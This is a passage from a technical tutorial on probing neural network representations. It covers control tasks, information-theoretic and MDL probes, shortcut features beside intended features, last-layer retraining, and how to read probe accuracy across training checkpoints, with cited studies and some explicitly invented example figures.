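| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the multilayer ones are far better at learning arbitrary tags, so their accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the control.

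Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of restricting the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer and choosing the right weight decay (an L2 penalty) raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Using fewer examples worked for parts of speech but hurt accuracy on the grammatical task. Dropout, then the most popular method, did not reliably help, and early stopping had little effect on part-of-speech probes. The methods that worked did so only for a narrow range of settings.

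Control accuracy can show an effect of training that is barely visible in part-of-speech accuracy. A linear probe for part of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version, but control accuracy was about 65% on the trained layer and 76% on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the trained layer makes word identity harder to use, so its probe must rely more on something closer to the part of speech itself.

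High control accuracy also depends on the network's activations, because activations that identify each word clearly make the control task easier for any probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this point about a probe that queries a language model through a prompt. The probe reached 74.5% on random word tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite.

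In the running example, the ten digits can take the place of the words. The shape label separates 5 to 9 from 0 to 4, and a control task groups the digits differently, for instance 0, 1, 5, 6 and 7 against the rest. Ignoring which group has which label, there are 125 other ways to split the digits into two groups of five. Of these, 25 match the real grouping for eight digits and 100 match it for only six, so a control should come from the 100. If the probe scores 82% on the real grouping and averages 81% over several controls, the network represents which digit it sees but shows little sign of the grouping it trained on. Some groupings are naturally easier because some digits look alike, so the untrained network needs the same controls.

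### The dispute over weak probes

Hewitt and Liang's advice was to prefer selective probes, which usually means weak ones. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. They took the purpose of probing to be estimating how much information a representation R carries about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state the property without seeing R, and H(T | R) is the number still needed after seeing R. A probe's cross-entropy, in bits, averages at least H(T | R), so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower limit on the information R carries about the property. The shape label in the balanced data has an H(T) of 1 bit, so if a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits, the activations carry at least 0.4 bits about shape. A better probe gives a tighter limit,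 so on this view the researcher should use the best probe available, however complex.

By the data processing inequality, BERT's vectors contain no more information about grammar than the sentence does. If each sentence gets different vectors, which is a mild assumption, they also contain no less. A perfect probe would therefore give the same answer for BERT as for the plain text, so it could not show what BERT had learned. Likewise, a perfect shape probe run on a series of checkpoints would score close to 100% at epoch 0 and stay there, because even an untrained network gives nearly every digit image its own pattern of activations.

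The usual reply is that information can be present but hard to extract, and that networks learn to make extraction easier. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this but objected that nobody had rigorously defined ease of extraction. They argued that counting a probe's layers was not enough, since one wide hidden layer can approximate almost any function. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is a large part of learning a language.

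Their experiments compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. For English parts of speech, BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and fastText 0.39, out of an initial 3.61. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it left 0.13 bits more uncertainty than fastText, which would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains the error in such comparisons as the difference between the two probes' shortfalls from a perfect probe. So even with 50 candidate probes per estimate, the results partly depended on how hard the information was to extract.

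Pimentel and colleagues' advice suits tests of whether information is present at all. Checkpoint probing usually tests whether information is linearly decodable, and a strong probe could hide a change in that.

### Measuring ease of extraction in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that reflects both the effort of learning a property and the final accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for n images, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe they share gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for p = 0.5, and 10 bits for p = 0.001.

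In their online code, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. Both then fit the same probe to those labels, use it to encode the next block, refit it on everything sent so far, and continue. With K classes, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ comes from the probe fitted to the first i blocks. The invented figures below are for 80 images and two classes. For simplicity, every image in a block gets the same probability.

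| Images sent | Images used for fitting | Trained network: p | Trained network: bits | Untrained network: p | Untrained network: bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 20 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 40 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 12.9 |
| Total | | | 19.2 | | 47.6 |

Encoding the 80 labels without a probe would take 80 bits. Suppose both probes reach the same test accuracy after fitting on all 80 images. The code for the untrained network is still two and a half times as long as the code for the trained one, because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy.

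Voita and Titov found large differences of this kind on real data. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, so accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. In a separate comparison of ELMo's first layer with a randomised version, the accuracies were 97.8% and 95.7%, and the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits. Code length was also more stable than accuracy, which ranked ELMo's two upper layers differently depending on the probe's random seed. Code length always ranked the first layer higher.

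The method needs only repeated fits of an ordinary probe. However, confident mistakes add a lot to the code length, and a probe fitted to ten images with a weak penalty makes many of them, so C has to suit each block size. The total also depends on the order of the images, so averaging over several random orders is sensible.

Another answer to the dispute is Immer and colleagues' Bayesian criterion, which selects the probe's complexity separately for each representation. It did not rank random representations above pretrained ones in any of 28 language tasks.

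### Networks trained on other labels

Even a large gain over the untrained network could come from training on any task with these images. A network trained to recognise anything in them may develop detectors for edges and strokes, which would help a shape probe. To check this, the researcher can train the same architecture to predict colour, using images in which colour and digit are unrelated, and then probe it for shape. If the probe reaches 70% accuracy on the colour network and 82% on the original, at least 12 points depend on what the original network was trained to predict.

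Training on another task can also reduce decodability. Zhang and Bowman trained some networks to reproduce their input sentences, including one trained on 63 million sentences. Using all the probe data, a probe on that network's first layer predicted parts of speech with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the untrained network. With 1% of the probe data, the trained network had the higher accuracy, at 80.1% against 74.5%.

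The researcher gets the upper reference by training the network on shape, with colours assigned at random, for the same number of epochs and fitting the same probe. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar pair of references for reconstructing image patches, with a random encoder as the lower reference and an encoder trained for reconstruction as the upper one. Suppose the shape-only network gives 97% and the original network gives 82%. If the untrained network gives 55%, the original network has covered 27 of the 42 points between the two references, or 64%. If the untrained network gives 80%, it has covered 2 of 17 points, or 12%. This percentage becomes unreliable when the references are close together, as they often are near 100%. The upper reference is also not a strict limit, since another architecture or a longer run might do better.

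### Reporting the gain with its uncertainty

The gain from training is the probe's accuracy after training minus its accuracy at step 0 of the same run, with C searched separately for each. The invented results below are for five runs with different seeds. Probe accuracy averages 82% after training, and there are two alternative sets of untrained results.

| Seed | Trained | Untrained (about 55%) | Gain | Untrained (about 80%) | Gain |
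| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 82.4 | 55.2 | 27.2 | 80.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 79.1 | 53.9 | 25.2 | 79.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 84.0 | 56.1 | 27.9 | 81.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 80.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 55.2 | 28.1 | 78.9 | 4.4 |
| Mean | 82.0 | 55.0 | 27.0 | 80.0 | 2.0 |

The gains in the first case have a standard deviation of 1.17 points. Dividing this by √5 gives a standard error of 0.52, and multiplying that by 2.78, the t-value for five runs, gives a 95% interval of 27.0 ± 1.5 points. Training clearly made shape more decodable. In the second case, the standard deviation is 1.73 points and the interval is 2.0 ± 2.1, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with no gain. The network may still have learned about shape in a way this probe cannot detect, as in the drug-discovery study.

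These intervals cover variation between training runs but not the sampling error from the 2,000 test images, which all the runs share. Resampling the test images with replacement and recomputing the mean gain each time shows how much uncertainty this error adds.

Untrained networks cost almost nothing to produce, so the researcher can also compare one trained network with many random ones. If k of B untrained networks score at least as high as the trained one, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the p-value

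p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If a trained network scores 82% and all 20 untrained networks score lower, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of the untrained networks reach 82%, p is 4/21, or 0.19. The test shows only whether the trained network's score is unusually high compared with those of random networks, so a report should give the size of the gain and its interval alongside the p-value.

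## Testing whether the intended feature survives beside a shortcut

Experiments published between 2020 and 2022 produced seemingly conflicting results on whether networks that rely on a shortcut also learn the intended feature. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments measured, how strong the correlation was, and whether the networks were already pretrained.

### Randomising one feature at a time

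Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity. They defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A linear feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates the classes. In a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate over five ranges of values, so separating them takes four cuts. One dataset had one linear feature and forty-nine 5-slab features.

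The image version, MNIST-CIFAR, places a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class consists of zeros above cars, and the other of ones above trucks. The digit and the photograph each identify the class, so ρ = 1.

To test whether a trained network used a feature, Shah and colleagues replaced its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random, and left everything else unchanged. The replaced feature is then unrelated to the label. They scored the networks by AUC, which is 1.0 when the outputs separate the classes perfectly and 0.5 when they carry no information about the class.

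Randomising all the 5-slab features left the AUC at 1.0 and hardly changed the distribution of the networks' output scores, while randomising the linear feature brought the AUC down to 0.5. A wide network behaved the same way on data with 249 complex features and one simple one. On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image networks depended entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Networks could also learn the 5-slab features, reaching 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the linear feature was removed.

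In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now a 7-slab, predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and got about 95% of test examples right. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the exceptions without learning the rule that explains them, presumably by memorisation.

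These tests show that the complex features had no effect on the output, but a probe might still have decoded them from a hidden layer. Shah and colleagues also analyzed the weights of a network with one hidden layer whose inputs include one linear and one 3-slab feature. They proved that early in training, the weights on the linear feature become roughly √d times as large as those on the 3-slab feature, where d is the number of inputs, while the weights on the 3-slab feature stay close to their random starting values. Since random units also pass on information about their inputs, a probe might decode the 3-slab feature from such a layer, but this would not be a result of training.

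### Decoding features before and after training

In the same year, Hermann and Lampinen's *What shapes feature representations?* used probes to compare networks before and after training. Each Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. Each Navon image shows a large letter made of small copies of another letter, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of these features, then fitted softmax probes on the frozen upper layers to predict each feature.

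Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet decoded colour perfectly, shape less accurately and texture least accurately. On the Navon images, probes on that layer identified each letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy fell in the fully connected layers that follow.

Training a network on one feature made that feature more decodable, unless it was already maximally decodable. Features irrelevant to the task became less decodable than in the untrained network, though probes still predicted them better than chance. Hermann and Lampinen call these changes enhancement and suppression.

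When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured the one that had been more decodable before training. With colour and shape, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, while shape was less decodable in two layers than before training. With shape and texture, the networks favoured shape. In further experiments, one feature defined the label and a second agreed with it in 10% to 90% of images. The second feature usually stayed as decodable as before training or became less so, and the change was similar at most correlation strengths. It became slightly more decodable only at 90%.

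In a last experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 zeros and ones. An easy feature depended linearly on the first 16, and a hard one was an exclusive-or computed from the other 16. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one. It learned a less accurate rule because that rule was easier to learn, much like the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment with a 95% reliable feature.

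Here the probes agreed with the tests of use. They could decode the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it, and non-linear probes did little better. The probes could still decode single input digits with about 80% accuracy, even when the feature the digits belonged to was irrelevant, but that is too low to recover an exclusive-or reliably. If a probe reads each digit correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the exclusive-or of two digits is correct 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and that of four digits only 56%.

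### Decoding at 0% worst-group accuracy

Kirichenko and colleagues reused the two-part images in 2022, under the name Dominoes. The top half always shows the shortcut, a 0 or a 1. The bottom half shows the intended feature, which is a 7 or a 9 in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights for 500 epochs at ρ = 0.95, 0.99 and 1.

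At ρ = 1 the networks got 0% right in their worst group, in line with the earlier results. Kirichenko and colleagues then blacked out the top half of the test images, but they noted that the network could still be responding to that half. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black square looks more like a 1.

They therefore fitted logistic regressions to the last hidden layer on group-balanced images. The probes had an L1 penalty, with C chosen from 0.1, 10, 100 and 1,000. At ρ = 0.95 and 0.99, the probes' worst-group accuracy almost matched that of a network trained without the shortcut. Even at ρ = 1, worst-group accuracy was high for the digits and the clothes.

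Training at ρ = 1 puts little pressure on a network to learn the bottom half, so Kirichenko and colleagues checked these last scores by training networks on the top half alone and probing them for the bottom half. Any success had to come from features the networks had learned for telling 0 from 1, or from features their architecture provided without training.

| Intended feature | Probe on a network trained on the shortcut alone | Probe after training at ρ = 1 | Probe after training at ρ = 0.95 or 0.99 |
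| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% | higher than the shortcut-only network |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | about the same as the shortcut-only network | higher |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | about the same as the shortcut-only network | higher |

For two of the three datasets, transfer from the shortcut therefore explains the probe's accuracy at ρ = 1. A probe can tell coats from dresses with 92% accuracy using features from a network trained without any images of clothes. For 7 and 9, training on the full images raised probe accuracy by about 7 points. That feature is barely harder to learn than the shortcut, which may be why the network learned some of it even though the shortcut was enough for the task. At ρ = 0.95 and 0.99, all three features were more decodable than transfer from the shortcut could explain.

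The same caution applies to Kirichenko and colleagues' coloured digits. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the earlier result at ρ = 0.995 and for other correlation strengths. A network trained on data without the correlation got 94.5%.

| ρ | Network | Probe on balanced data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.9 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.995 | 0% | 80.4% |
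| 1 | 0% | 77.3% |

As ρ rises, the network's accuracy collapses while the probe's declines slowly. But the probe gets 77.3% even at ρ = 1, where using shape rather than colour gives the network no advantage on any training image. Since Alain and Bengio's probes reached 98% on an untrained MNIST network, a good part of the 77.3% could come from the architecture. The 80.4% at ρ = 0.995 is only three points higher, so it is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of its accuracy doesn't depend on training.

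### Last-layer retraining

If the intended feature is decodable from the last hidden layer, replacing the output layer with the probe should give a network that uses it. Kirichenko and colleagues turned this into a method of correcting shortcuts, often called last-layer retraining; their own name for it is deep feature reweighting. It works as follows:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on the correlated data and discard its output layer.
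2. Compute the last hidden layer's activations for held-out images and standardise them.
3. Keep every image from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, choosing C by worst-group accuracy on images set aside for the purpose.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The tests used two image datasets and two text datasets. In Waterbirds, the network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and the shortcut is negation words. CivilComments asks whether a comment is toxic, and comments that mention certain groups of people are more often toxic.

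| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. They fall because the new output layer relies less on the shortcut, which helps on the common groups.

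The gain on Waterbirds came mostly from the frozen features. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained every layer from scratch on the same balanced images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%, so the balanced data alone could not have produced the gain.

Other tests on Waterbirds also suggest that the network processes bird and background largely separately. Its output score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Replacing the background with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7% without retraining. For a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. If the output is roughly the sum of a bird part and a background part, a new output layer can shrink the background part and keep the bird part.

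*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) reports this separation in the weights of small networks. The inputs were lists of +1s and −1s. The label was the product of one set of entries, and the shortcut was the product of another, smaller set. During training, the hidden units divided into a group with large weights on the shortcut's entries and a group with large weights on the intended feature's entries. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by reducing the output weights of the shortcut units. Li and colleagues found signs of similar subnetworks in their L1 experiment, but an L1 penalty produces short lists of units whether or not such subnetworks exist. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem, at least for networks this simple, by reading the division directly from the input weights.

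### How much came from pretraining

The Waterbirds network had a large advantage over the Dominoes networks. It started from weights trained on ImageNet, whose photographs include many birds. With only 4,795 training images, Waterbirds itself offers much less to learn from. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources by retraining the last layer of three kinds of network:

| Network before the last layer was refitted | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
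| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset itself only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, a network that had not been trained on the dataset came within about four points of the full result. Without ImageNet pretraining, retraining reached 53.9%, close to guessing between two classes. The ease of decoding bird type in the usual Waterbirds experiment therefore mostly shows that training with a shortcut did not destroy existing features. CelebA gives better evidence of learning, because a logistic regression reached 85.0% worst-group accuracy on features learned from its photographs alone, shortcut included.

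Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, confirmed the Waterbirds result with more networks. One of these, ConvNext Large, was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the same bird species. Its worst-group accuracy after retraining was 94.0% with features from before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with features from afterwards. Izmailov and colleagues advised against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. When checkpoint probing starts from a pretrained network, that network at step 0 takes the place of the untrained baseline.

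They also used retraining to find out why some training methods cope better with shortcuts. The strongest of these methods, group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds it reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, group DRO reached 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. On all their datasets, no method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a retrained last layer. Group DRO had found better output weights for features that ordinary training had also learned.

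Varying weight decay while training the network gave a similar result on CelebA. The network trained without weight decay had worst-group accuracy about five points below the best setting, but its features were the best after retraining. Ranking the features by the network's outputs would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

Izmailov and colleagues also fitted probes for the shortcuts. On CelebA, gender became less decodable during training in many networks, even though the networks relied on it. On Waterbirds, the decodability of the background showed no consistent change. These networks could use the shortcut without making it more decodable because the pretrained features already contained it.

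### Why the results differ

Shah and colleagues measured use, while Kirichenko and colleagues mostly measured decodability, so their findings can both be true of the same network. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, applied both kinds of test to MNIST-CIFAR with a small fully connected network. Swapping the digits between classes in the test images raised the error to nearly 100%, while swapping cars with trucks left it unchanged. Yunis then retrained the network from scratch many times, each time blocking the weight directions most important in earlier rounds. In late rounds, swapping cars with trucks led to errors above 60%, so the networks now relied heavily on the photographs.

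This change barely showed up in linear probes on the middle layers. The probes distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy in early rounds and 69.3% (± 3.9 points) in late ones. Yunis took the increase as a sign that the later networks extract more information from the photographs. That may be right, but the probes alone are weak evidence for it, especially because each probe used the combined activations of five networks. The early figure is also close to the 61.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from features learned on digits alone.

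Hermann and Lampinen also used probes, but they reported that features were suppressed, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues reported that they survived. The difference is partly due to the baseline. Suppose a probe decodes shape with 90% accuracy before training and 75% after, and chance accuracy is 14%. Shape has been suppressed relative to the untrained network but is still easy to decode. The choice of layer also matters, because suppressed features were most decodable in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and less decodable in the fully connected layers after it.

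Correlation strength explains much of the rest. Suppose a network for two equally common classes uses only the shortcut. Its loss is lowest when it gives the class suggested by the shortcut a probability of ρ. The gap between this probability and the correct answer is 1 − ρ on the usual images and ρ on the exceptions. Now add a unit that is +1 when the shape belongs to class 1 and −1 otherwise, with an output weight of zero. The slope of the loss along that weight has the size

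ρ(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)ρ = 2ρ(1 − ρ)

Before training, when every prediction is about 0.5, the slope is 0.5. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the pull towards shape is therefore 4ρ(1 − ρ) times as strong as it was at the start:

| ρ | Remaining pull towards shape |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 4% |
| 0.995 | 2% |
| 1 | 0% |

At ρ = 1, the network can stop learning as soon as it has learned the shortcut, as in most of Shah and colleagues' experiments. At ρ = 0.99, a weak training signal for the intended feature remains, and over 500 epochs it can produce a good representation of that feature.

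The calculation assumes that the network cannot memorise the exceptions. If it can, its errors on them shrink and the pull fades before the network has learned a general rule. This is probably why a 95% reliable shortcut kept Shah and colleagues' networks from using the 7-slab features. Hermann and Lampinen trained on only 256 examples in their exclusive-or experiment, so memorising would have been easy there too.

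Qiu and colleagues removed this possibility by giving their networks new examples at every step. Even at ρ = 0.99, the networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. The shortcut delayed this, and the delay grew sharply once ρ passed a threshold. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended feature slowed learning noticeably. With a limited dataset, slower learning led to worse final performance. A hard feature, a strong correlation and a small dataset therefore each make the intended feature less likely to become decodable. Pretraining can make up for all three if the pretrained network already has the feature.

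In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) showed that on data with an exclusive-or pattern, the preference for simple features grows stronger late in training. Their proof assumes that a four-unit network converges in a particular way, which they checked by experiment. They predicted that features from the middle of training would be more useful for new kinds of data, and their tests on MNIST-CIFAR images supported this. Probing only the final checkpoint could therefore miss a feature that was easier to decode earlier.

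### Features that take up little of the variance

In all the experiments so far, networks predicted one label from competing features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed this competition by training networks to output two features separately. The easy feature was the value of one input digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, so a failure to learn one could not explain any difference between their representations.

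Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented a feature by using linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value, then calculating the share of variance explained. The easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one. Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap arises because the network can compute the hard feature, an exclusive-or, in many ways, which spreads its variance over several intermediate patterns, while there is only one simple way to copy a digit for the easy feature.

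The penalty restricts a probe more when its feature varies little, as the hard feature does. At a fixed C, the probe for the hard feature can therefore score lower even if the network has learned both features equally well.

Reducing the activations with PCA can hide the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but was no better than guessing on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions. With more easy features in the network, the hard one moved to directions with even less variance. A researcher who uses PCA to shrink a wide layer before probing should check that the result holds with many more components, or with all of them.

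The easy feature also has an advantage when the two features are correlated in the data used to fit the classifier. Lampinen and colleagues fitted new classifiers to the frozen network features, using a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were weakly predictive, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more predictive, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one.

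Simple features do not always dominate, though. In convolutional networks without residual connections (links that let a layer's input bypass it), colour explained the most variance, as expected. In ResNets, which have these links, shape explained more than colour, even though the networks had learned colour first. The bias changed again when the images contained several objects and the labels had only two values. Dropout combined with the Adam optimiser could also reverse it in small networks. The share of variance therefore has to be measured for each network, and it can't replace measuring a probe's accuracy or testing whether the network uses the feature.

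## Reading probe accuracy across epochs

Probing the full series of checkpoints gives one accuracy curve for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. To interpret them, the researcher also needs the network's own accuracy on the same group-balanced images. The invented figures below continue the running example, with both probes fitted to the last hidden layer.

| Epoch | Colour probe | Shape probe | Network, all images | Network, images where colour conflicts with class |
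| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93% | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 66% | 52% | 5% |
| 5 | 100% | 74% | 58% | 17% |
| 20 | 100% | 83% | 66% | 33% |
| 50 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 43% |
| 200 | 100% | 90% | 73% | 47% |

After one epoch, the network gets 52% of the images right on average. It gets 99% right when an image's colour agrees with its class and 5% when the two conflict, so it answers almost entirely by colour. The colour probe could not have shown this, because it already scored 93% before training.

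The probe's accuracy on shape rises from 62% to 83% by epoch 20, but the network still mislabels two thirds of the conflicting images. Training has made shape much easier to decode, while the output still depends mostly on colour. At epoch 200 the probe's accuracy is 17 points higher than the network's, a gap that new output weights could close.

The colour probe's accuracy stays at 100% from epoch 1 onwards, even though the share of conflicting images that the network labels by colour falls from 95% to 53%. Probe accuracy can therefore stay flat while the network's behaviour changes substantially.

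### How the onset moves

The onset of a feature is the first checkpoint at which its probe passes a stated threshold. In the example, the choice of threshold alone can move the onset of shape from epoch 5 to epoch 50, or remove it altogether:

| Threshold | Onset of colour | Onset of shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0 | 5 |
| 80% | 0 | 20 |
| 85% | 0 | 50 |
| 95% | 1 | never |
| Halfway from untrained to final accuracy | 1 | 20 |

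An onset at epoch 0 means that the feature was decodable before the network was trained. The halfway rule accounts for the different starting points by setting the threshold at 96.5% for colour and 76% for shape, but the threshold depends on when training ends. If another 200 epochs raised shape accuracy, the threshold would rise too, and the onset might move later.

The measured onset also depends on checkpoint spacing. With a 70% threshold, the onset for shape lies between epochs 1 and 5, but without the epoch-5 checkpoint it would appear to be epoch 20.

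Onsets are more stable when the threshold falls on a steep part of the curve, because sampling error shifts the crossing less there than where the curve is nearly flat. Between epochs 5 and 20, shape accuracy rises by about 0.6 points per epoch, so an error of 0.9 points (one standard error for 2,000 images) shifts the crossing by about one and a half epochs. Between epochs 50 and 200, accuracy rises by only 2 points in total, so with a threshold of 89%, an error of 0.7 points would shift the crossing by about 50 epochs.

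Using the first checkpoint that crosses the threshold also biases the estimated date early. Suppose ten successive checkpoints all have a true accuracy 1.5 standard errors below the threshold, and each is tested on its own images. The chance that at least one passes by luck is about 50%. Testing every checkpoint on the same images reduces this bias because it makes the errors at neighbouring checkpoints similar. Requiring two consecutive checkpoints above the threshold reduces it further.

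*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter in a language model. The study probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps from the start of training. Each probe had to distinguish between two versions of a sentence. In one dataset, the versions differed in a morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted". In another, the moral meaning depended on context, such as whether someone gave bread to a hungry or a wealthy stranger. The study defined onset as the first checkpoint where probe accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, was at least 0.70.

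| What the probe had to detect | Onset (steps) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy from word counts alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morally loaded word | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning in context | 5,000 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Grammatical errors | 6,000 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

The last column shows scores from a classifier that uses no network, only which words occur. It already beats the threshold on the first two datasets, so their onsets mark when single words became easy to read from the activations. The onsets also follow the order of this classifier's scores exactly. Reblitz-Richardson therefore treats the order as a sign of how well single words predict the answer, and bases the claim about moral meaning on a different test, in which probes fitted on three kinds of sentence transferred to a fourth that shared almost none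 of the deciding words. Accuracy on this test passed 0.70 at step 3,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000.

The onset of 5,000 steps for moral meaning comes from an average over four random splits of the probe data. The individual splits gave onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps. In two of the four, moral meaning came after grammar, which was tested on only one split. All four splits used the same training run, so the figures don't measure variation between runs.

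That variation can be large. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that near the point where an ability emerges, runs with different random seeds fall into clusters that generalise differently. They also cite a 2019 study by Saphra and Lopez in which syntax emerged before semantics. In OLMo-2, sentiment came before grammar. The two results need not conflict, because the datasets may differ in how well single words predict the label.

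### A feature's correlation with the output and its decoded correlation

Qiu and colleagues followed such curves on their lists of +1s and −1s, where they could set the difficulty of each feature exactly. They used two kinds of feature:

- A parity feature is the product of its d entries. Changing any entry flips the result, and knowing all but one of them gives no information about it. The difficulty of learning it grows exponentially with d.
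- A staircase feature is +1 if x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. With three entries, x₁ alone predicts it 75% of the time, so a network can learn it term by term. Its difficulty grows only polynomially with d.

For a feature f and a network with output score h(x), the output correlation is the average of f(x) × sign(h(x)) over group-balanced data. It is 1 if the network's predictions always match the feature and 0 if they are unrelated to it. The decoded correlation is the same average after logistic regression has refitted the last layer to predict f on balanced data. A correlation of r corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + r)/2. At epoch 50 of the running example, shape would have an output correlation of 0.42 and a decoded correlation of 0.76. For colour, the values would be 0.56 and 1.

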